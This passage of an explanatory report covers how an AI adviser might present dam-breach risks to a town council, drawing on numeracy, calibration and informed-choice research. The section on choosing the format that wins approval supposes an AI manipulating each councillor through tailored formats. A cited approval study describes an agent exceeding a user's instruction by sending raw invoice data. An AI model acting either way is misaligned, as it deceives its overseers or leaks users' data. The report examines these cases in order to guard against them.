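More numerate people made a different mistake. Some participants rated a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and no possible loss. Others rated the same bet with a loss of 5 cents whenever it failed. The second bet is slightly worse, with an average value of $1.71 instead of $1.75, yet the more numerate rated it more attractive. The less numerate rated the two bets about the same. Peters argues that $9 means little by itself, but people who readily compare numbers see that it is large next to 5 cents. An adviser could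 cause the same mistake by listing a £2,000 legal fee beside the £8 million saving. The fee would make the saving look better without changing the danger to the valley.

Later studies suggest that these differences are real but small. Zhu and Feldman repeated the experiments with 860 Americans and again found that numeracy affected the results for the exam scores, the jellybeans and the bets. Chambers (2023), in *Assessing the replicability of specific links between numeracy and decision-making*, judged the replication broadly successful. But the link between numeracy and the effect of wording explained only about 1% of the variation in exam ratings. Sobków, Jurewicz and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Numeracy in Judgment and Decision Making*, found no significant evidence of this link among 209 Polish speakers, but a sample of that size would usually miss such a small effect.

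A numeracy score does not reliably predict what a particular person will get wrong. Even in the original jellybean experiment, two-thirds of the less numerate participants chose the better bowl.

### Formats that narrow the gap

Reducing the effort needed to understand information seems to help less numerate people most. Dieckmann describes experiments in which 303 people chose between hospitals using figures on cost and quality, mixed with less useful facts such as visiting hours. Putting cost and quality first and highlighting them improved understanding among the less numerate but not among the more numerate. Deleting the less useful facts helped both groups. The less numerate also found it easier to understand "nurses per 100 patients", where a higher number is better, than "patients per nurse", where a lower number is better.

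Less numerate people can sometimes compare risks that they cannot estimate accurately. In another study in Dieckmann's review, 201 women estimated their chance of dying from breast cancer within ten years. Less numerate women overestimated it more, but numeracy did not affect how women compared their risk with that of an average woman their age. This is another reason to put "three times as likely" near the start of the council's statement, beside the absolute figures.

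Aids that help people understand ordinary risks may not work for very small ones. Familiar comparisons on a risk ladder especially help less numerate people, but Bonner and colleagues report that they did not help women distinguish between very low risks of chromosomal problems in pregnancy. The dam's risk is also very low, so the adviser should not rely on a comparison to explain it.

Pictures help some people with some tasks. In an exploratory analysis, Sobków and colleagues found that visual aids improved less numerate people's judgements about what a diagnostic test result meant. In one of the hospital experiments, less numerate people chose better hospitals more often with simple black-and-white symbols than with coloured traffic lights, while more numerate people did better with the traffic lights. In the experiment by Kandel and colleagues, plain side-by-side charts drew the lower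 scorers to the worse drug, but the scores combined numeracy with graph reading, so the result does not show which weakness was responsible. An adviser should check that a person can read a picture before relying on it.

People can also trust a format that is wrong for them. Dieckmann describes a survey in which 115 people read a doctor's estimate of a cancer risk. The least numerate trusted words more than numbers, and the most numerate trusted numbers more. An AI that followed these preferences would give the least numerate councillors words like "unlikely", which people interpret in very different ways.

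### Asking one question, then changing the format

An adviser can adapt a statement without measuring anyone's numeracy. It should start with a format that works for most people, which for the dam means whole numbers with one denominator, both options side by side and the subtraction already done. It can then ask one question about the plan, such as "What would the chance of a breach be if the council refused?" The right answer is about 20 in 100,000 over 20 years, compared with 60 if it approved. A wrong answer indicates what to change:

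| The councillor's answer | What has probably gone wrong | What to show next |
|---|---|---|
| "There would be no chance of one." | The councillor has missed the existing risk. | The 20 and the 60 in two columns headed "Refuse" and "Approve" |
| "About 20%." | The councillor has lost the denominator. | A grid of 10,000 squares with 2 coloured, beside one with 6 coloured |
| "The same as if we approved." | Both chances seem too small to tell apart. | "Three times as likely with the plan, or 40 more breaches in 100,000 towns" |

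Every version must give the same event, period, probabilities and number of deaths. One question can't detect every misunderstanding, but unlike a general numeracy test, it checks whether the councillor understands this plan.

Testing people first has other drawbacks. Bonner and colleagues note that numeracy tests intimidate many people, including doctors. A councillor who fails the choir puzzle may feel unfit to vote on the dam, and has learned nothing about it from the test. Secret tests can also offend people. In focus groups held by Richter and colleagues, people with limited health literacy disliked it when doctors handed them an information sheet upside down to see whether they could read.

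Guessing from a person's vocabulary is quicker but unreliable. Doctors in the same study found it hard to tell which patients had limited health literacy, and fluent readers may still struggle with figures. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* (2026) puts 31% of adults at Level 1 or below in literacy or numeracy. It puts 26% that low in literacy and 25% in numeracy, so about 5% are low in numeracy alone. They make up about one in five adults with low numeracy, and they read too well for an adviser to notice the problem from their writing. The opposite error is also likely. An AI that judged by vocabulary might simplify the figures for an engineer writing in a second language. Among people who couldn't take the full survey because of a language barrier, 31% had some education beyond secondary school.

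Language models make it easy to rewrite a statement for each reader, but a rewrite can introduce errors. *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (2026) evaluates an app for a related task, explaining doctors' notes to individual patients. Those notes are hard to read largely because of jargon and abbreviations, whereas a rewritten risk statement must also keep its probabilities intact. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) warn that chatbots may interpret words like "rare" as lay people do. A model converting a leaflet's "rare" into a number for a patient who prefers numbers might then write 10%, at least a hundred times the official meaning. Replacing numbers with words is also risky, because most of the models that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested chose words that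 matched the figures poorly.

A trial of adapted statements should measure the statements' accuracy separately from readers' comprehension, because a reader can understand a simple sentence that is false. It is safer to have ordinary software calculate the figures and put them into a few formats that people have written and checked, so that the language model only chooses which format to use.

### Choosing the format that wins approval

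An adviser that can choose a format for each person can also choose the one most likely to win the person's approval. Peters observes that a communicator who believes scientists exaggerate a risk will find percentages more useful, while one who believes the public underestimates it will prefer frequencies.

The format can sway experts too. In research that Peters describes, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists considered whether to discharge a patient from hospital. When they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The Making Numbers Meaningful review found no general difference between these formats in how likely an event seems, so the effect may depend on the frightening images that "20 out of every 100 patients" brings to mind. But an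 AI would not need a general rule if it could learn from each councillor's past votes which format tends to persuade that person.

Small effects on individuals can decide a vote. Suppose each of 11 councillors, voting independently, has a 45% chance of approving the plan after reading a neutral statement. The plan then has a 37% chance of winning a majority. If versions tailored to each councillor raise their individual chances of approving it to 55%, the plan's chance rises to 63%. Every version could be accurate, and no councillor could discover the pattern by reading only their own. This could happen without the AI intending it, because an AI whose developers reward it for approvals may learn to favour persuasive formats.

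An AI could also abuse the check question by rewording the risk until a reluctant councillor gave in. It should change the format only when the councillor gets a fact wrong or asks for a change, never because they intend to vote no. It should ask supporters the same question as opponents, since a councillor may favour the plan only because of a misunderstanding.

Two safeguards would make abuse easier to detect. The first is a fixed core statement that everyone receives before any adapted version. It gives the main benefit, the chance of a breach under each option and the worst outcome. The council can agree on the statement's layout before knowing what the AI will propose. The statement can still be slanted, but all the councillors see the same slant and can object to it together.

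The second is a record of every version the AI showed, the order in which it showed them, and its reasons for changing the format. An auditor could then check whether likely opponents received more reassuring versions than likely supporters. The record could embarrass councillors who needed several explanations, so the council could publish the versions and let only the auditor see who received them.

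### One layered statement for a mixed council

When a group has to debate and vote together, one layered statement may work better than several versions. If one councillor has read "three times as likely" and another "40 more in 100,000", they may spend the meeting arguing about whose figure is right. A shared text avoids this and doesn't single anyone out as bad at maths. Councillors can also quote it to each other and to residents.

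The first layer has to be enough by itself, because some people will read no further. For the reservoir, it could say: "The dam would almost certainly hold for the next 20 years, with or without the plan. The plan would save £8 million. It would also triple the chance of a breach, from 20 in 100,000 to 60 in 100,000. Most breaches would kill about 100 people, but one in ten would kill about 1,200, more than half the people in the valley." The second layer would add the grids and the separate chances of the two kinds of breach, and the third would give the range of uncertainty, the omitted cases and the engineers' calculations.

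People with limited health literacy in Richter and colleagues' focus groups also wanted information step by step, with more detail if they asked for it. These were six people talking about their doctors, so their preference is only weak support for giving a council information in layers. The hospital experiments provide a better reason to keep the first layer short, because both groups understood the important figures better when the researchers removed the rest. However, an adviser could hide an unwelcome fact by moving it to a later layer, so the existing risk and the deadliest breach should always stay in the first, even if leaving them out would make it easier to read.

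## Testing whether the decision-maker weighed the risks correctly

A councillor may vote for the reservoir plan because they considered the danger and accepted it, or because they thought the dam couldn't fail. The vote is the same either way, so someone has to test how the councillor used the information. Approval, satisfaction and recall are the easiest things to measure, but none of them can distinguish the two cases.

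### Approval, satisfaction and recall

Approval can be high even when understanding is poor. *Attitude, knowledge and informed choice towards prenatal screening for Down Syndrome* reports on 275 women, 221 of whom took the screening test. For 68.3% of the women, the choice matched their attitude to the test. Of the 219 women whose attitudes were not neutral, only 31 (14.2%) both followed their attitude and knew enough for their choice to count as informed.

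People's opinion of a message is also a poor guide to whether it worked. *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* (1998) describes an experiment with 1,402 American homeowners, who imagined learning that their home had extra radiation. Some read the resulting chance of lung cancer, while others read only how the radiation compared with the normal level outdoors. They rated the comparison slightly less clear than the chance (3.10 against 3.23 out of 4), but it did far more to make a large danger seem larger than a small one. Satisfaction with the decision is even weaker evidence when the disaster is rare, because almost no one who accepts the danger will have reason to regret it.

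Someone who can recall a figure may not have understood it or used it. A councillor can repeat "6 in 10,000" but mistake it for the chance in a single year, or vote on the savings alone. Researchers nevertheless test knowledge more than almost anything else. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 reviews of how researchers measure informed choice and informed consent. In one of them, 156 of 179 questionnaire items were about knowledge or understanding. Few studies checked whether people's choices matched their values, although most definitions of an informed choice require that they do.

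### Seven criteria for a risk message

Weinstein and Sandman (1993), in *Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages*, set out a broader list for messages that explain how large a risk is. They illustrated it with tests of messages about radon in homes, but each criterion has a version for the reservoir:

| Criterion | Question for the reservoir statement |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | Do councillors understand what it says? |
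| Agreement | Do they accept its recommendation or interpretation? |
| Dose-response consistency | Does a breach worry them more at 60 in 10,000 than at 6 in 10,000? |
| Hazard-response consistency | Do they worry more about a breach than about hazards that carry less risk? |
| Uniformity | Do councillors who face the same risk respond alike? |
| Audience evaluation | Do they find the statement helpful, accurate and clear? |
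| Types of failure | When it misleads people, does it do so in the less harmful direction? |

Both consistency criteria require responses to rise with the size of the risk, and by the same reasoning equal risks should get equal responses. These criteria are the most useful for an adviser because a persuasive message can't meet them just by pushing everyone in the same direction. A statement that frightened every councillor would score well on uniformity, and might on agreement, but it would fail on consistency if their answers stayed the same when a researcher changed the risk.

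Two of the criteria need care when the adviser is an AI recommending its own plan. Agreement with the recommendation measures how well the AI persuaded the council, and the council has no reason to want to be persuaded. Uniformity is a fair criterion for members' beliefs about the risk but not for their votes, because votes also depend on values.

### From teach-back to a tenfold change in risk

*Teach-back* is a method from medicine in which the listener explains the information in their own words. The speaker corrects any mistake and asks again. The AI could ask a councillor, "How would you tell someone living below the dam what changes if the council says yes?" A good answer would give the main points of the council's statement, including the risk the dam already poses.

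A councillor who answers by repeating "three times as likely" has given little evidence of understanding the risk. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar problem in a puzzle game where a person told an AI which pieces to place without seeing its board. The AI often confirmed an instruction by repeating the person's own vague description, which gave little evidence that it had picked the right piece. It helps to ask the councillor for something the risk statement didn't contain, such as how many of 100,000 towns would have a breach only because of the plan (the answer is 40). Even a councillor who explains the risk perfectly may not use that understanding when voting.

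Questions about the gist, or essential meaning, are a slightly stronger test than teach-back because everyone answers the same question and nobody has to judge a free-form explanation, but they still test only knowledge. The trial in *Improving treatment decision-making in bipolar II disorder* used 14 forced-choice questions that covered both the gist and the numbers. A council could ask whether a yes vote would leave the chance of a breach unchanged, double it, triple it or multiply it by ten.

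An *invariance* test checks whether people make the same choice, as they should, when they see the same facts in a new format, such as a 99.94% chance that the dam holds instead of a 6 in 10,000 chance that it breaches. If many switch, the format is influencing the result. People who are asked twice may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Giving different formats to different people avoids this but takes a large sample. A researcher needs about 390 people for each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point shift in approval. A council of 11 is too small, so the AI's developer would have to test the format on members of the public before any council relied on it.

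A councillor who rejects every plan passes an invariance test, so the researcher also needs to test *sensitivity* by changing a fact that ought to matter and keeping the wording the same. If the chance of a breach rises from 6 to 60 in 10,000, support for the plan should fall. Not every vote has to change, because some councillors may accept both risks and others neither. To test an individual councillor, the researcher can keep changing the risk until the vote switches, then ask whether the councillor would defend switching at that level of risk.

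Presenting several versions of the plan also makes it possible to count reversals. A councillor who refuses the plan when the risk is 6 in 10,000 but approves it when the risk is 20 in 10,000, with everything else the same, has made a reversal, which is a clear sign of confusion whatever the councillor's values are. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested language models this way, checking how often a model chose a weaker word for a higher probability.

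The radiation experiment shows how badly people can do on a sensitivity test. Each homeowner read one of three news stories and a personal test result, then answered four questions about how dangerous and frightening the radiation was, for a combined score of 4 to 23. When the radiation came from radon, increasing the stated cancer risk from 40 to 400 in 1,000 raised the average score from 13.9 to 16.2. When it came from sand used at a nuclear waste site, homeowners told of a 1 in 100,000 risk reacted no differently from those told of 1 in 1,000,000. The dam's risk lies between these two ranges, so we can't predict from the experiment how a council would do.

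A chart helped. It combined a risk ladder with familiar risks and the level at which the authorities recommend action:

| Source of the radiation | Cancer risk | Threat score, figures only | Threat score, figures and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radon | 40 in 1,000 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| Sand from a nuclear waste site | 1 in 100,000 | 12.6 | 10.5 |
| Sand with natural uranium | 1 in 100,000 | 9.8 | 7.6 |

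The fairest comparison is between the radon and the natural sand, because neither story gave people much cause for anger. The radon was 4,000 times as dangerous, and the chart roughly doubled the gap between their scores, from about 4 points to about 8. The natural sand and the waste-site sand carried the same risk but got different scores with or without the chart, which fails the requirement that equal risks get equal responses. Someone had used the waste-site sand illegally, and whether anger about that is an error or reflects people's values is a separate question from whether they understood the risk.

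People can also pass a sensitivity test without understanding the risk. The comparison with outdoor radiation widened the gap between people's reactions to radon and to waste-site sand about as much as the chart did, yet it gave them no information about their chance of cancer. If the normal level of a substance were dangerous, the same comparison would falsely reassure people. Researchers should therefore check what people believe the probability is, as well as whether their reactions move in the right direction.

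### Comparing the vote with values stated beforehand

The most demanding check is whether the choice fits the person's own values. In medicine, the best-known version is the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice (Marteau and colleagues, 2001). As Sprosen and colleagues describe it, people answer eight knowledge questions and rate their attitude to a medical test on four scales, and the researchers record whether they take it. Someone who knows enough makes an informed choice by taking a test they like or declining one they dislike, so accepting the test doesn't by itself count as success.

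The measure's weakness is that it turns matters of degree into yes or no. The screening trial *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* acknowledges that the result depends on where researchers put the cut-offs. Critics also object that the original measure ignores whether people thought the decision over. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan* used a Dutch version that added deliberation as a fourth part. This version required four right answers out of six and counted "I do not know" as wrong.

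Another problem for a council is that the measure relies on people's feelings about the test, which can come from a misunderstanding. A councillor who thinks modern dams never fail will like the reservoir plan and vote for it, so attitude and vote will match. The knowledge questions are supposed to catch this, but in the mammography trial six of the seven questions tested concepts and only one tested a number. It would be better to ask councillors, before they see the plan, what risks they would accept and for what benefit.

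Suppose a councillor says beforehand that they would accept at most a 5 in 10,000 chance of a breach over 20 years. The plan carries a 6 in 10,000 chance, but the councillor votes for it. That vote needs explaining, and there could be several reasons for it. The councillor may have misread the figure as 6 in 100,000, in which case the adviser should correct the mistake and let them vote again. Or they may have meant the limit to apply only to the risk the plan adds, which is 4 in 10,000, in which case the vote is consistent with their limit.

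The councillor may also have changed their mind. They named the limit without knowing about the £8 million saving, and a person can reasonably accept slightly more danger for a large benefit. Or they may reply that 5 and 6 are too close to distinguish when the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 20. That is a fair point, but the same range includes 20 in 10,000, which is four times their limit. The limit itself may have been a guess, since people's answers about tiny chances depend heavily on how the question is asked. A follow-up question with concrete options would help to show how firmly they hold it.

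A refusal would be consistent with the decision-maker's stated limit but could still rest on a mistake, such as reading 6 in 10,000 as 6 in 100. The adviser should handle check questions the same way for supporters and opponents of the action, and accept "I changed my mind" as an answer.

### Separating misreading from poor choices

When people choose badly, they may have misread the information or read it correctly and acted on it badly. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, by Hullman, Wu and colleagues, describes a way to measure the loss from each error separately. It compares people with an imaginary perfect reasoner who knows how often each situation arises and extracts all the information a display contains.

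To use the method, a researcher has to specify the possible truths, how the displays relate to them, and how many points each answer earns. *Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (2024), which applies the method to charts of data with added noise, explains that the perfect reasoner's expected score is then the highest average score participants could achieve.

Suppose a researcher shows people many invented dam plans. Half carry a low risk and are worth £8 million each to the town. The other half carry a high risk and would leave the town £12 million worse off, counting the danger. People first say whether each plan's risk is low or high, and they are right about 90% of the plans of each kind. They then approve 80% of the low-risk plans and 30% of the high-risk ones. The average results per plan are:

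| Who decides, and how | Average gain per plan |
|---|---|
| Someone with no information, who does best by refusing every plan | £0 |
| The actual participants | £1.4 million |
| A perfect reasoner who knows only what the participants said about the risk | £3.0 million |
| A perfect reasoner who reads the plans directly | £4.0 million |

Misreading the statement costs £1.0 million a plan, the difference between the last two rows. Participants' failure to follow their own readings costs another £1.6 million. A clearer statement might recover the £1.0 million, but reducing the larger loss requires something else, such as help in comparing the saving with the danger.

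The method can also show that people know more than their answers suggest. In one experiment that *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* reanalyses, people looked at charts, estimated the chance of winning with a new player, and decided whether to hire that player. Their estimates scored poorly but varied with the charts in a way that a perfect reasoner could have used, and their hiring decisions were nearly as good as the information behind them allowed. A councillor who writes down the wrong percentage may still vote sensibly, which is another reason not to rely on recall.

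Testing this requires someone to put a value on every outcome. In an experiment, the researcher tells participants how many points each outcome is worth. On a real council, each member would have to say how much danger they would accept to save a pound, and the result would be only as reliable as those answers.

### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses readers' forecasts to test the adviser, whereas the tests so far examine the reader. It calls a language model *linguistically calibrated* if its text leads readers to make calibrated forecasts, meaning, for example, that the answers to which readers give a 60% chance turn out right 60% of the time. On this definition, a model that writes "unlikely" is judged by the probability readers infer from the word, even if that differs from the model's own estimate.

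Band and colleagues also trained a model to meet the standard. They had it write many paragraphs on the same question, and another model merged these into one paragraph whose confidence in each claim reflected how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs gave the same answer, the summary would express about 90% confidence in it. The first model learned from these summaries, then wrote new paragraphs and received a higher reward when a reader gave the true answer a higher probability. A program simulated the reader during training, but human readers took part in the final evaluation.

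People who read the finished model's text were much better calibrated than readers of a similar model trained only for accuracy, and their answers were about as accurate. Calibration also improved on science questions and biographies, which were not part of the training, but simulated readers made the judgments in those tests. The human readers were told to ignore what they already knew, whereas a councillor who has lived below the dam for 40 years will use that knowledge when judging the risk.

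A test of calibration should be paired with a test of sensitivity, because calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Band and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it expressed the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy, in everything it wrote. Similarly, an AI that gave every dam the average risk for all dams could be right on average without giving a council any information specific to its own dam.

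Later work has extended the idea. *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (2025) applies it to decisions instead of forecasts, judging market summaries by how well human and AI investors pick stocks after reading them. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) allows for readers who interpret the same wording, such as "possible", differently. Its system estimates the range of interpretations, uses past accuracy to correct the average, looks up hedging phrases that fit, and has a model rewrite the answer. This improved calibration by up to 58%, but language models supplied the interpretations, so nobody yet knows how much it would help human readers.

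In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared models trained with five different proper scoring rules as the reward. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting their honest probability. In theory, all such rules encourage the same honesty, but the models differed in their calibration and in the kinds of error they made. The model trained on the logarithm of the probability, the reward Band and colleagues also used, had the lowest calibration error.

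In its present form, this approach does not work for rare disasters. Another common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and what happened. If the dam's true risk is 6 in 10,000, a reader who believes it is 2 in 10,000 scores worse than one who believes the true figure by less than a millionth of a point on average, while a reader who guesses 50% scores worse by about a quarter of a point. Training a model on that score would give it almost no reward for conveying the difference between 2 and 6 in 10,000, although that difference is the reservoir plan's entire effect on the dam's risk.

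The outcome won't show whether the councillors weighed the risk properly either. Another 20 years without a breach, like the dam's clean record so far, would be almost no evidence that the estimate was right, and even weaker evidence that the councillors had weighed it properly. A breach wouldn't prove that they had voted badly, because a sound decision to accept a small risk can still end in disaster. Records from 1,000 similar dams could reveal a tenfold error in the estimates, but they wouldn't show what any council understood.

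For the reservoir, it makes more sense to compare readers' forecasts with the estimate the AI's text was meant to convey. If that estimate was 6 in 10,000 and readers come away thinking it was 6 in 100, the text has failed. This test can be run without waiting to see whether the dam breaks. The accuracy of the engineers' estimate needs a separate check.

### Reporting both kinds of error

A warning can make people more cautious without making them better at telling good proposals from bad ones. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, November 2026) tested warnings about AI answers to health questions on 500 American adults. One group saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The others first read cards that described particular risks, with an example conversation for each, and some also read how language models produce such errors.

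People who read the cards reported less trust than those who did not (2.73 against 3.13 on a five-point scale), and trust fell further when the cards dealt specifically with health. The two groups did not differ significantly in their confidence about deciding when to rely on AI (3.85 against 3.97). However, the cards raised confidence among people who knew more about AI and lowered it among those who least enjoyed analytical thinking.

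Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, and everyone saw the same AI answers, so even a rise in confidence would not have shown that people had learned to reject wrong answers and accept right ones. Lower trust is an improvement if people had trusted the AI too much, but is harmful if they now ignore good advice.

The approval study by Hossain and colleagues measured both. Their 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an AI agent's requests, half of them harmful. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a file, then asked to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool were both permitted, so nothing in the request itself looked wrong. Each person used one of four approval screens:

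| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% |

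Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising the same facts seemed to reduce harmful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The study had only 20 people per screen, too few to show whether the new layout helped. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each layout.

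Approval of legitimate requests also fell, by about 6 points between the first screen and the last. But the gap between the approval rates for legitimate and harmful requests grew from 37 points to 62, so people were better at telling the two apart. If they had only become more suspicious, both rates might have fallen by similar amounts. Hossain and colleagues warn that a screen fails if it makes people reject everything, and a report that gave only the fall in harmful approvals would hide that failure.

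The number of legitimate requests refused for each harmful one stopped also depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose only 1 request in 100 were harmful and people approved the same shares of harmful and legitimate requests as in the study. Out of 10,000 requests, people using the fullest screen would refuse about 31 more harmful ones and about 580 more legitimate ones than people using the plainest screen. That would be justified to prevent payroll leaks but not misfiled emails. People would probably also be less attentive when nearly every request was harmless, so they could make more mistakes than these figures assume.

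The puzzle study found a similar problem with expressions of doubt. Among its 210 participants, those who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the messages described each piece precisely and expressed doubt about the wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones. But the researchers had used their knowledge of which moves were wrong to place those doubts. When the doubts instead followed the AI's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its mistakes, people deferred to them but made no better decisions.

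The right vote on a reservoir plan depends on the voter's values, so nobody can label a yes vote harmful or legitimate in advance. The limits people state beforehand can replace those labels. A developer could ask several hundred people for the highest risk they would accept for an £8 million saving, then show each of them a plan whose risk is well below or well above that limit. The two error rates are the share of people who approve a plan above their limit and the share who refuse a plan below it. A vivid account of 1,200 deaths might halve the first rate and double the second, so a council choosing how its AI should describe dams would need both rates.
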